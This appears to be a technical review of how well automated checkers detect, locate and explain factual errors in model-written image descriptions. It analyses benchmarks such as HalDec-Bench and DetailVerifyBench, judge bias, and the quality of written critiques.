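The captioners vary widely in ability, which makes these correlations look more impressive than they are. The 14 captioners fall into three fairly clear groups by their average share of correct sentences per description: five between 46% and 68%, six between 78% and 88%, and three between 95% and 97%. A checker that put every captioner in the right group but ordered each group at random would still get an average ρ of 0.87. Someone choosing between two current captioners needs to know how well the checker orders captioners within the top group, and three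 captioners are too few to measure that.

### Why ranking is easier, and when it goes wrong

Let *p* be the share of a captioner's sentences that are true, *f* the share of true sentences that the checker flags, and *m* the share of false sentences that it misses. The share of sentences that pass is then

*s* = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*m* = *m* + *p*(1 − *f* − *m*).

If *f* and *m* are the same for every captioner and add up to less than 1, *s* rises whenever *p* rises. The checker then ranks the captioners correctly, apart from chance, even if it misjudges many individual sentences. With *f* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2, for example, a captioner with 95% true sentences scores 86.5%, and one with 85% scores 79.5%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but the better captioner still ranks higher.

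Gemini 2.0 Flash was too lenient with all 14 captioners, yet its ranking of them is nearly perfect. It accepted 74% of LLaVA-1.5's sentences, where people accepted 59%, and 96% of mPLUG-Owl3's, where people accepted 82%. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, reports the same pattern for text. Changing the judge model moved the scores up or down with the judge's strictness but preserved the order of the systems.

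The checker can rank captioners in the wrong order if *f* or *m* differs between them. Suppose *f* is 0.1 for two captioners, but the checker misses 20% of the first one's errors and 80% of the second one's, because those are subtler.

| | True sentences (*p*) | Errors missed (*m*) | Sentences passed (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First captioner | 95% | 20% | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 86.5% |
| Second captioner | 93% | 80% | 0.93 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.8 = 89.3% |

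The less accurate captioner now wins. It would do so whenever the checker missed more than 40% of its errors.

Differences in false alarm rates can distort rankings even more among accurate captioners, because almost all their sentences are true. If the checker missed 20% of both captioners' errors but flagged 11.5% of the first one's true sentences and 10% of the second one's, it would rank the two equally. A slightly unusual writing style could easily cause a difference that small.

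VNLI-Critique's error rates must vary between captioners. If it flagged 7% of true sentences and missed 26% of false ones for every captioner, as estimated above for the whole dataset, it would pass about 58% of MiniGPT-4's sentences and 91% of GPT-4o's. It actually passed 49% and 95%, much closer to the human figures of 48% and 97%. It must therefore be stricter with MiniGPT-4, the weaker captioner, and more lenient with GPT-4o, which helps here because it keeps their scores further apart. Weak captioners may make more obvious mistakes, but the checker may also have learned to associate their style with errors. In that case, it would underrate an accurate new captioner with a similar style.

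Checking more sentences reduces chance errors but does not reduce this kind of bias. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, studied five language models as judges of chatbots, using 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In 23 pairs of chatbots, voters clearly favored one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably picked the favorite in 22 of these pairs after only 25 verdicts per pair. GPT-6 Luna still failed to do so in 16 pairs, even with 100 verdicts per pair.

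The study also shows that not every judge produces good rankings. Agreement on single comparisons was low for every judge, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance between two raters) of at most 0.30. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking of nine chatbots ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Haiku and Flash-Lite. VNLI-Critique's Kendall correlations are slightly higher, between 0.91 and 0.93, but people's preferences between chatbots are more subjective than factual details such as the color of a car. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of proactive behavior in AI assistants, compared judges with one another instead of with people. Kappa for single labels was between 0.35 and 0.46, while the Spearman correlations between the judges' rankings were between 0.64 and 0.89.

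Han and Kim warn about small rankings because, for each of their judges, randomly placed errors could have produced the observed correlation. The correlation alone therefore couldn't show whether a judge was biased. A ranking of 14 captioners isn't much larger than theirs. Agreement between checkers isn't a safe test of bias either, because Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached one wrong conclusion about the 23 pairs, and it was the same one.

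A team that needs accuracy figures as well as an order can label a sample of each captioner's sentences, estimate *f* and *m*, and solve the formula for *p*:

*p* = (*s* − *m*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

For the first captioner in the table, this gives (0.865 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.95, the correct value. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that this kind of correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

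### Whole descriptions

VNLI-Critique's scores for whole descriptions are less accurate than its scores for sentences. For every captioner, the overall share of sentences it judges correct is within four points of the human figure, and the average difference is about one point. The share of descriptions it judges wholly correct is sometimes much lower than the human figure.

| Captioner | Sentences per description | Wholly correct, by people | Wholly correct, by VNLI-Critique |
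|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 83% | 73% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 2.0 | 71% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.8 | 68% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.0 | 64% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL | 9.8 | 41% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 5.6 | 4% | 6% |

A single false alarm fails a description, so longer correct descriptions are more likely to fail. Suppose the checker flags 3% of true sentences, independently of one another. A correct description then passes 94% of the time if it has two sentences, 83% if it has six, and 69% if it has twelve. That last rate would reduce Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from the 64% based on human labels to about 44%, close to the checker's 43%. Missed errors raise scores by letting faulty descriptions pass, which may explain why Qwen2-VL's score is too high.

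As a result, VNLI-Critique ranks Qwen2-VL above Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the share of descriptions that people judged wholly correct was 23 points higher for Gemini. This mistake barely lowers the rank correlation, which is still 0.981, because Spearman's formula uses only the captioners' positions, and these two swapped adjacent ranks.

This criterion also favors short descriptions in the checker's ranking. mPLUG-Owl3 ranks second both there and in the human ranking, but only eighth by the average share of sentences that people labeled correct. Because its descriptions are two sentences long, the checker also has few chances to wrongly flag a correct sentence.

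*OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier measures of hallucination for rewarding short, cautious text and proposes a score that also rewards coverage. A language model lists the objects in a description, and image-analysis tools look for each one in the picture. Precision is the share of listed objects that the tools find. Recall measures how well the list covers a reference set of objects, which can be taken from a human description or from the tools themselves. The final score is the F1 of the two. A cautious description with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.3 would score 0.46, while a fuller one with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7 would score 0.79. OVFact checks only objects and their visible attributes, so it could complement a sentence-level checker but wouldn't replace one.

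## Where checkers fail

DOCCI-Critique contains few errors by strong captioners. HalDec-Bench, which Saito and colleagues released in March 2026, has thousands of labeled sentences from newer captioners, and general models do much worse on these sentences. The study does not include VNLI-Critique, so its performance on them is unknown.

### How HalDec-Bench works

Ten captioners wrote about 93,200 of the benchmark's 104,300 labeled sentences, describing images from COCO and from CC12M, a large collection of web pictures. For the other 11,200 or so, a language model wrote scene descriptions, five image generators turned them into pictures, and people checked the text against the pictures. In total, about 16,800 sentences are false.

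Annotators labeled each sentence "correct," "incorrect" or "unknown." They used "unknown" for sentences that can't be checked against the image, such as a claim about a smell or about an object too small to recognize. Saito and colleagues left these sentences out of the evaluation, although many of them would count as errors under DOCCI-Critique. Leaving them out makes the labels more reliable, but it means the evaluation doesn't test checkers on a kind of sentence they have to deal with in practice.

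If one trusted annotator or any two annotators marked a sentence as incorrect, the researchers reviewed it, so a small error could count even if most annotators had missed it, unlike under a simple majority vote. When the researchers later re-examined 539 labeled sentences, they agreed with 97% of the labels.

Each checker scored single sentences without the rest of the description. Saito and colleagues computed AUROC separately for each captioner. The table omits three of the eight captioners included in the averages.

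| Checker | ShareGPT | CogVLM | GPT-4o | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2 | 87.4 | 80.7 | 54.2 | 75.8 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 69.8 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5 | 81.1 | 69.7 | 55.1 | 64.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-4 400B | 81.1 | 81.3 | 71.9 | 53.0 | 65.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.8 | 70.4 | 65.5 | 55.9 | 62.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 69.7 | 58.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 65.9 |
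| TripletCLIP | 50.7 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 52.0 |
| *Share of sentences that are false* | *26.6%* | *8.5%* | *8.2%* | *7.6%* | *6.5%* | |

The paper attributes the 6.5% error rate to GPT-5 in one place and to Gemini-3-Pro in another. The label counts in its appendix show that the rate is GPT-5's.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were VNLI-Critique's closest rivals on DOCCI-Critique, but on HalDec-Bench they trail the leaders by about ten points or more, so beating them is less impressive than it seemed. General ability with images doesn't reliably predict how well a model checks descriptions. Qwen3-VL-235B beats Llama-4 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, but its HalDec-Bench average of 68.8 is lower than Llama-4's.

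### Better captioners make subtler errors

GPT-5-mini's AUROC falls from 81.5 on ShareGPT's sentences to 55.1 on Gemini-3-Pro's. Suppose the scores of true and false sentences follow two bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off is set so that GPT-5-mini flags 10% of true sentences. It would then catch about half of ShareGPT's false sentences but only about 14% of Gemini-3-Pro's. Gemini-3-Pro also makes fewer errors, so about 10% of the flags on its text would be right, compared with 64% on ShareGPT's.

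No checker in the study scored an AUROC above 62.2 on Gemini-3-Pro's text. Some of this could be due to chance or wrong labels. The benchmark has only about 190 false sentences by Gemini-3-Pro and 145 by GPT-5, so each AUROC has a margin of error of four or five points. Wrong labels also distort scores more when errors are rare. On the pessimistic assumption that 3% of Gemini-3-Pro's sentences were true but labeled "incorrect," these would make up about 40% of its supposed errors, and a checker with a real AUROC of 80 would score about 68, which is still above 55.

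How hard errors are to catch seems to depend on the kind of mistake, and a low error rate alone doesn't make them harder to catch. CogVLM and GPT-4o get almost the same share of sentences wrong, but GPT-5-mini scores 81.1 when checking CogVLM's text and 69.7 when checking GPT-4o's. A captioner that understands most scenes well makes its remaining errors on details that are hard for any model to see.

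Results on the generated pictures support this explanation. One language model wrote all of the descriptions for these pictures, so differences in writing style can't explain differences in the checkers' scores. GPT-5 scored 84.9 on pictures by Stable Diffusion 3.5, where 66% of the sentences didn't match the picture. It scored between 67.4 and 72.0 on pictures by four generators from OpenAI and Google, where 9% to 20% of the sentences didn't match.

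### Checking one's own text

Gemini-3-Pro is the best checker on average, but it scores only 54.2 on its own descriptions. Every checker does badly on those descriptions, so the low score is weaker evidence of bias than the comparison with GPT-5. Gemini-3-Pro roughly matches or beats GPT-5 on every other captioner's descriptions, but scores six points lower than GPT-5 on its own.

GPT-4o shows the pattern more clearly. It scored its own false sentences higher than Llama-4's false sentences, and nearly the same as its own true ones. To test more models on their own and one another's text, Saito and colleagues also labeled descriptions of 500 images each from Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma-3 27B. Both models were much worse at checking their own descriptions than those written by other models.

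The simplest explanation for why a model checks its own descriptions poorly is that it will probably misread the same details it misread when writing them. It could also be biased toward its own phrasing. Choosing a checker from a different model family than the captioner is a precaution against both problems.

The effect isn't universal, though. GPT-5 is the second-best checker of its own text, behind Gemini-3-Pro. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Gemma-3 27B had to say which type of error, if any, a text contained. Its answer matched at least one annotator's for 54% of its own texts, a higher rate than it achieved on texts from three of the four other models. The comparison is rough because accuracy also depends on how many of each model's texts contain errors and which types they contain.

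### Opening sentences and plausible sentences

Checkers give higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a description, whether they are true or false. Saito and colleagues found this with both GPT-4o and Llama-4. Neither model was given a sentence's position in the description, so the cause must be in the sentences themselves. Captioners usually open with a general statement about the scene, and such statements are common in models' training data.

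This tendency is partly justified, since first sentences are the least likely to contain errors in HalDec-Bench. Errors are most common in the second to fourth sentences and become rarer again after the sixth, where captioners often write general closing remarks. A checker that trusts general statements will be right more often than not, but it will tend to miss descriptions that get the main subject wrong from the start.

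A related problem is that false sentences often sound more natural than true ones. To measure this, Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a random image, which would provide almost no information about it, and calculated the probability Llama-4 400B assigned to the sentence. False sentences were more probable on average, and the pattern was similar with the correct images.

The expectation that led a captioner to mention a fork beside the broccoli could thus lead a checker to accept it. But Llama-4 can't be judging by plausibility alone, because it scores an AUROC of 81.1 on ShareGPT's text, and a checker that just preferred probable sentences would score below 50.

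### Directions and numbers

Annotators sorted the errors into types such as wrong objects, attributes, numbers, positions and directions. For many captioners, the most common errors are in attributes such as color and texture. Checkers miss direction and number errors most. Among false sentences, they give these two types the highest scores on average. For example, a sentence with a direction error might say that a bird's head is turned left when it is turned right.

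Both types of error are hard to catch because everything the sentence mentions may be in the picture. A checker that looks for a bird, a head and a fence post will find all three, but to catch the error it has to work out which way the head is turned. Similarly, when a captioner counted eleven flamingos as eight, a checker looking for eight flamingos could find them in the photograph.

### What more computation gains

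Averaging the scores of two checkers usually helps. The table shows the results for Llama-4 109B and GPT-5-mini, which are about equally good overall.

| Captioner | Better of the two checkers | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 81.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5 | 65.8 | 68.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 56.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama-4 109B | 73.0 | 72.3 |

Averaging the two checkers helps except on Llama-4's own text, where Llama-4 scored only 59.9 and pulled the average down. The gain is also small on Gemini-3-Pro's text, where help is most needed. Averaging removes mistakes that only one checker makes, so it can't do much about details that neither can detect.

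Asking one model repeatedly has a similar effect. When Saito and colleagues had Llama-4 109B reason briefly before scoring, its AUROC on GPT-4o's text rose from 67.5 to 71.1. Averaging ten such answers raised it to 75.0, with most of that gain coming from the first five. Reasoning helped GPT-4.1-mini less, changing its scores by −2.4 to +4.5 points depending on the source of the text.

Showing checkers each sentence without its context could make them look worse than they are. Saito and colleagues tested this on text from three captioners by adding all the preceding sentences to the prompt. GPT-5-mini gained 1.1 points on ShareGPT's text but lost 0.7 on LLaVA-NeXT's and 1.6 on CogVLM's. Llama-4 showed no clear gain either, partly because the longer prompt made it give more answers in the wrong format.

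So missing context doesn't explain these general models' low scores. It might still affect VNLI-Critique, which was trained to judge sentences with the earlier text included.

### Why older tests looked easier

Checkers score higher on older collections of false captions than on the captioner-written text in HalDec-Bench. GPT-5-mini scores 94.6 on FOIL, where a program replaced a word in a true caption, and 92.4 on SugarCrepe, where a language model wrote the false versions. Gemma-3 27B scores 91.8 on FOIL but only 60.6 to 67.6 on text from four captioners in HalDec-Bench.

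One reason is that HalDec-Bench sentences are longer, which gives a checker more to verify. They average 17.8 words, compared with between 11 and 12 for FOIL and SugarCrepe captions. The errors are also different. A program that swaps "dog" for "cat" does so regardless of how hard the animal is to identify, whereas a captioner makes its mistakes where the image is hard to read.

M-HalDetect has real errors, but they all come from InstructBLIP. GPT-5-mini scores 85.4 on this dataset, only four points above its score on ShareGPT's text, so most of this checker's drop comes from newer captioners.

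### Finding the wrong words

After a checker correctly rejects a sentence, someone still has to find the error. Saito and colleagues told four models that each sentence they were given contained an error, and asked them to mark the wrong words. A marked passage counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the passage that people had marked was at least 0.3. IoU is the number of words in both passages divided by the number in either.

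This standard is lenient. In the sentence about the racing car, the wrong words are "on the side." A model that marked "with the number 16 prominently displayed on the side" would pass with an IoU of 3/9, or 0.33. Even so, the best model tested, Llama-4 400B, marked the right place only 24.2% of the time on average. The test didn't include GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro, which might do better.

*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a harder task. Gemini-3-Pro wrote descriptions of 1,000 images, averaging more than 200 words each, and annotators corrected the mistakes while changing as little as possible. Comparing the two versions showed which words were wrong. The models being tested had to copy out each original description and tag every wrong word, without being told whether there were any.

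| Model | F1 on real errors | F1 on planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. The scores on real errors are very low, partly because the errors are sparse. The 200 descriptions of DOCCI photographs contain only 69 errors, about one for every 430 words, so even a few false alarms sharply lower precision. Errors are more frequent in the descriptions of movie frames, at about one for every 70 words.

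Wang and colleagues also don't explain how they scored the roughly 37% of descriptions that contain no errors, for which recall is undefined. If each one counted as zero, no model could score above 0.63, and the best score would still be only about a fifth of that.

Self-preference isn't visible in these results. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the descriptions, yet it found errors in them more successfully than GPT-5.4 did.

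The models were best at finding misread text, where Gemini-3-Pro located 40% of the wrong words. Errors in spatial relations were the most common type and among the hardest to find, and no model located more than 16% of those words. Expectations about what a scene normally contains also led models to miss errors. One description of a Mac screen mentioned a Safari icon that wasn't there, and most of the models missed the mistake, probably because the dock usually has one.

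### Planted errors are easier to find

For the second column of the table, Wang and colleagues planted errors in the corrected descriptions and tried to make them hard to detect. Gemini-3-Flash changed details in the text, and GPT-5.2 then looked for the changes without seeing the image. Any change it found was too easy, so they removed it and told Gemini-3-Flash why it had failed. After two rounds, GPT-5.2's F1 with the image had fallen from 0.63 to 0.43, and a third round made no difference.

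Even so, most of the models found these errors far more easily than real ones. Removing implausible changes ensures that a model needs the image to find the error, but the relevant detail may still be easy to see, unlike in real errors.

Planted errors are still useful for comparing models. The rank correlation between the two sets of F1 scores was 0.86. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* reports a similar result for errors that people wrote on purpose. Across ten judges and four languages, scores on these errors had correlations of 0.71 to 0.92 with scores on the output of five models. A test with artificial errors can therefore show which of two checkers is better, but it will probably exaggerate how well either one works.

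### Help from a reference description

*ZINA* (2025) introduces a system that finds and corrects wrong words. One model lists the suspicious words, then a second model reviews each one and proposes a replacement. The training and test data include 6,854 model-written descriptions in which 211 annotators marked the errors. On 400 test descriptions, the system reached an F1 of 45.2%, compared with 29.4% for GPT-4o.

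These scores look much better than those in DetailVerifyBench, but the *ZINA* prompts also include a human-written description of the image. GPT-4o scored 27.0% with that description and no image, so adding the image raised its score by little more than two points. Much of the task was comparing two texts, and the results don't measure how well the system would work without a trusted description.

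The same system did much better when it didn't have to find the exact words. On MHaluBench, an older benchmark in which it only had to label whole claims or sentences, its macro-F1 was between 83% and 86%. The gap is large, but the datasets differ, so not all of it is due to the task.

### When people mark different words

Annotators often disagree about which words are wrong, and this limits the scores in any test of this kind. SHROOM-Visions, a competition that 27 teams entered in 2026, had three people mark each text. Most of the texts were answers to questions about images, rather than long descriptions, and were written in English, French, Italian or Chinese. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best average IoU, measured on characters instead of words, was 0.51.

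That may be close to what people could achieve. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 80% and 86% of the characters marked by any of the three annotators were marked by only one of them, so each annotator marked, on average, between 38% and 47% of those characters. The competition scored each system against everything that any of the three marked, so a single careful person could easily have got a low score.

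Texts without errors also affect the scores. Annotators marked nothing in 16% to 26% of the test items, depending on the language, and a system got full credit for leaving those items blank. The systems left 31% to 46% blank, so they missed every error in many texts. The ranking was also uncertain. When Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the English test items, the winning team's rank ranged from first to tenth.

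Ehsan and colleagues came first in French, Italian and Chinese by combining five checkers built on four open models. They marked a character if at least two of the five checkers flagged it. On their English development data, this gave an IoU of 0.39, compared with 0.37 for the best single checker and 0.36 when one vote was enough. Requiring four votes also lowered the score to 0.36, because it left too many real errors unmarked.

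Characters flagged by more checkers also tended to be marked by more annotators. On average, 0.1 annotators marked a character that no checker flagged, compared with 2.1 for a character that all five flagged. Counting flags from different models could therefore help an editor decide which passages to look at first, although the relationship is loose for individual characters.

### Training on one kind of image

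The best results for locating errors come from a narrow task. In *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (November 2026), Basak, De and Desarkar trained small models to list the wrong words in descriptions of drone photographs. They used 4,884 labeled examples for training and 1,232 for testing.

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
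| Always answering "no error" | 49.1 | 38.3 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.6 | 71.9 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 64.8 | 76.2 | 70.0 |
| InternVL3-1B, trained for the task | 81.1 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| InternVL3-8B, trained for the task | 82.2 | 76.6 | 79.3 |

About half of the test descriptions have no errors, so a program that never looks at the image gets an F1 of 43%. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini mainly by reducing false alarms, but training helped more. Even a trained model with one billion parameters beat the version of GPT-5.4-mini that used reasoning, and it took about 0.06 seconds per image instead of 5.2.

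Some of this advantage probably comes from learning patterns in the dataset, where mistakes often involve the same objects, such as trucks and cars. The study doesn't show how well the trained models would do on other photographs. A team that checks one type of image and can afford a few thousand labels may not need the models to work on other types.

Descriptions with several errors remained difficult. The 8B model found the error in 84% of descriptions with one, but found every error in only 40% of the 269 descriptions with more than one. If it had an independent 84% chance of finding each error, it would find both errors in about 71% of descriptions with two. Unless many of the 269 descriptions have five or more errors, the model must be less likely to find each error when there are several, perhaps because it tends to stop after the first. An editor who fixes every error the checker lists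 should therefore run it again on the corrected text.

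## Written critiques and how good they are

A written critique can show an editor both where a sentence is wrong and what the image contains instead, while marking the wrong words shows only where. In one example by Gordon and colleagues, a description mentions a woman with a yellow umbrella, but according to VNLI-Critique's output, she is holding a yellow fan. The description also puts a few people in the background, where the output lists only a tree trunk and a brick wall. An editor could use these critiques to correct both sentences without seeing the image.

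### How VNLI-Critique learned to explain errors

When a correct sentence is flagged as wrong, the model is likely to invent a fault, because the critique prompt presupposes an error. Training encouraged this because the model learned to write critiques only from sentences that annotators had rejected. It had no critique examples in which the right answer was that nothing is wrong.

Training on some correct text could reduce this problem. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to criticize video descriptions, including accurate ones, for which the model had to write that the caption needs no edits. A sentence checker trained this way could withdraw a mistaken flag, though it might also withdraw some correct ones.

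The training target was the longest of the annotators' rationales. For the flamingos, this rule would select a rationale with an inexact count. Length helps in other cases, such as the mural's background, where two of the three rationales mention only the missing checkered flag. The longest also confirms the blue, white and red, so an editor knows what to keep.

The rule also makes the critiques less reliable than the labels. A label needs a majority of the five votes, but a rationale is one person's work that nobody voted on. Suppose three annotators reject a sentence, two because a color is wrong and one because they misread a shadow. If the third writes the most, the model learns a mistaken explanation for a correctly labeled sentence. If two annotators notice different errors, the model learns to name only one of them. Merging the rationales, as Gordon and colleagues suggest, would help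 when annotators notice different errors. Choosing the rationale that agrees best with the others might be enough to avoid mistaken explanations.

### The human ratings

Gordon and colleagues had people rate critiques written by VNLI-Critique and five general models. They took sentences from DOCCI-Critique and M-HalDetect that annotators had already labeled false, and gave every model the critique prompt. Five raters saw each critique with its image and sentence, and marked it "Correct," "Incorrect," "Neutral" or "Nothing to assess."

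A rater gives one answer for the whole critique, even when it makes several claims. In an example from the rating form, the sentence describes a banana in an art installation, peeled halfway, with its exposed end resting on a light bulb. The model's critique is that the banana "is not peeled at all" and that a rock is resting on a spoon, which is balanced on the banana. The rater has to check the peel, the rock and the spoon, although the sentence mentions neither a rock nor a spoon. The critique also doesn't mention the light bulb. If the banana is unpeeled, the critique is right about the peel, and a rater could reasonably choose "Correct." But an editor who relied on the critique might leave a nonexistent light bulb in the description.

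The table shows the percentage of critiques that raters judged correct and relevant.

| Model | DOCCI-Critique | M-HalDetect |
|---|---|---|
| VNLI-Critique | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0 | 58.1 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 44.2 | 62.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 36.0 | 48.0 |

Gordon and colleagues don't report how many critiques the raters saw, but all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of critiques if each model explained 342 sentences from DOCCI-Critique and 179 from M-HalDetect. In that case, VNLI-Critique beat GPT-4o by one critique on each dataset, and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat VNLI-Critique by one on M-HalDetect. The top scores have margins of error of about five points on DOCCI-Critique and six on M-HalDetect, so these differences are too small to rank the models.

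VNLI-Critique leads Gemini 2.0 Flash by 29 critiques on DOCCI-Critique. This lead is probably real, but it disappears on M-HalDetect. The three smaller general models are clearly worse than the top three, by at least 16 points on both datasets.

VNLI-Critique's verdicts on DOCCI-Critique are clearly better than GPT-4o's, but its critiques are only about as good. One possible reason is that the critique prompt removes the hardest part of the task, which is deciding whether anything is wrong. Matching GPT-4o's critiques is still a good result for a model with 9.7 billion parameters.

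The ratings covered only false sentences, so it is unknown what VNLI-Critique writes about true ones. When a sentence had two errors, raters didn't record whether the critique named both. They also didn't separately judge whether the proposed correction was true. For example, "There are ten flamingos, not eight" could identify the right error but give the wrong number. Nobody rated the annotators' own rationales in the same way, so it is unclear how close 73% is to human performance.

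An experiment by Cen and colleagues suggests that these distinctions matter. They took human critiques of video descriptions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage them in different ways. They then trained a model on each version and tested how often it scored a corrected description above the original. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Critiques used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 89.8 |
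| Correction removed ("not white" instead of "black, not white") | 67.2 |
| One of the errors left out | 56.6 |
| A false point added or substituted | 47.1 |

False points did the most harm, although the three kinds of damage may not have been equally severe. A critique given a single rating of "correct" could still have any of them.

### How many errors get a correct explanation

A checker has to find an error before explaining it. If it flags 80% of false sentences and 73% of its critiques are right, then 0.80 × 0.73 ≈ 58% of errors get a correct explanation, assuming the two rates are independent.

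Flagging an error and explaining it correctly are probably not independent, because a model that can recognize an error should be better at both. Gordon and colleagues sampled false sentences whether or not VNLI-Critique would have flagged them. Suppose it flags 80% of false sentences, and its critiques are right for 80% of those and 45% of the ones it misses. The average would still be 73%, but 64% of errors would be both flagged and correctly explained. With an 80% flagging rate and 73% critique accuracy, the true figure could be anywhere from 53% to 73%.

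False alarms reduce the share of critiques worth reading, because a critique that finds fault with a true sentence is always wrong. For the hypothetical checker that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of true sentences, about 71% of flags but only about 52% of critiques would be right on the weaker captioners' text. On GPT-5's text, about 36% of flags and 26% of critiques would be right.

*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) measured both stages on a related task, in which a critic compares a generated picture with its prompt and writes instructions for an image editor. The baseline critic, Qwen3-VL-8B, examined 1,324 pictures that didn't match their prompts. It proposed a repair for 52.7% of them and identified the right error and object in 39.4% of all the pictures. About three-quarters of its proposed repairs had the right diagnosis (39.4/52.7), which is similar to the best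 ratings on DOCCI-Critique. But it proposed repairs for only about half the pictures, so most of them got no correct explanation of what was wrong.

The critic also reviewed 888 pictures that did match. It proposed repairs for 65, and the editor spoiled 23 of them. Some of the critic's diagnoses of real errors were backwards. When a picture had too few objects, it suggested fewer 84 times and more only 33 times. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the object detector supplying the correct answers may have undercounted in some of these cases.

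They also tested a version of the critic that could list several errors. Before training, its list matched the correct one exactly for 33.3% of the faulty pictures, and it got at least one item right for 43.6%. Training raised the share of exact matches to 70.8% and lowered the share of correct pictures for which the critic suggested changes from 22.0% to 6.5%. The training data included correct pictures with the instruction to keep them, which VNLI-Critique's critique training lacked.

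A benchmark can also combine the two stages in one score. *Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses 448 mismatched image-text pairs and 222 matching ones. A model gets credit for a mismatched pair only if its verdict and explanation are both right, and for a matching pair if it accepts the pair. This is stricter than scoring verdicts alone, but the total depends heavily on the mix of pairs. A model that rejected every pair and explained 73% of the mismatches correctly would score 49%. Separate scores for the two kinds of pairs would show that it accepted none of the matching ones.

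### Mismatch Quest and planted errors

VNLI-Critique learned from explanations that people wrote. *Mismatch Quest* (Gordon, Bitton and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, used explanations written by a language model instead. The researchers started with accurate captions and had Google's PaLM 2 change one detail in each and explain the contradiction. For a computer-generated picture of a glass of blue liquid, PaLM 2 changed the liquid in the caption to red and wrote the explanation "The liquid is blue, not red."

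PaLM 2 also identified the wrong words and named the object to look for. A text inference model then removed examples in which the new caption didn't contradict the original or the explanation didn't follow from it. For the remaining examples, an object detector drew a box around the named object in the image. This produced about three million training examples. In a manual check of 300, 91% were valid.

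When an error is planted in a caption, the correction is already known. If the original caption is accurate, a correction such as "blue, not red" is accurate too, whereas an annotator can misjudge a photograph. However, planted errors tend to be easier to detect than real ones. Each false caption also contained only one planted error, which may be why the trained models often named a single error when there were several.

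*Mismatch Quest* tested models on a set of 2,008 examples, keeping only those on which three annotators agreed. People also rated 250 outputs from each of six models. For the best model, a version of Google's PaLI-X trained on the new data, they accepted 75.7% of the explanations, 80.1% of the words it marked as wrong and 63.5% of its boxes. They accepted 29.9% of the explanations by LLaVA-1.5, which didn't have this training. PaLI-X's 75.7% isn't comparable to VNLI-Critique's 73.4%, because VNLI-Critique had to explain errors in long descriptions and its test didn't require annotators to be unanimous.

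The study also shows the risk of replacing raters with an automatic score. Gordon and colleagues used a text inference model to estimate how well each explanation followed from a reference explanation. This score correlated better with the human ratings than the other text metrics they compared. But it was higher for mPLUG-Owl (0.63) than for LLaVA-1.5 (0.57), even though raters accepted only 14.2% of mPLUG-Owl's explanations, less than half of LLaVA-1.5's share.

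### Critique and correction in VISCO

In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested critiques of step-by-step answers to questions about images. The questions came from 18 datasets on subjects such as mathematics, text recognition and spatial relations. Seven models wrote 1,645 answers with 5,604 steps, and annotators found 1,346 of the steps wrong. Three people wrote an explanation for each wrong step.

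The tested models had to label every step and explain any errors. GPT-4o compared their explanations with the human ones, and in a check of 100 explanations, it agreed with manual judgement 80% of the time.

In the table, step F1 measures how well a model finds wrong steps. Explanation F1 uses the same calculation but counts a wrong step as found only if the explanation is also right. Dividing explanation F1 by step F1 gives the share of correctly flagged steps that the model explained correctly.

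| Critic | Step F1 | Explanation F1 | Found errors explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.2 | 39.8 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.1 | 37.6 | 65% |
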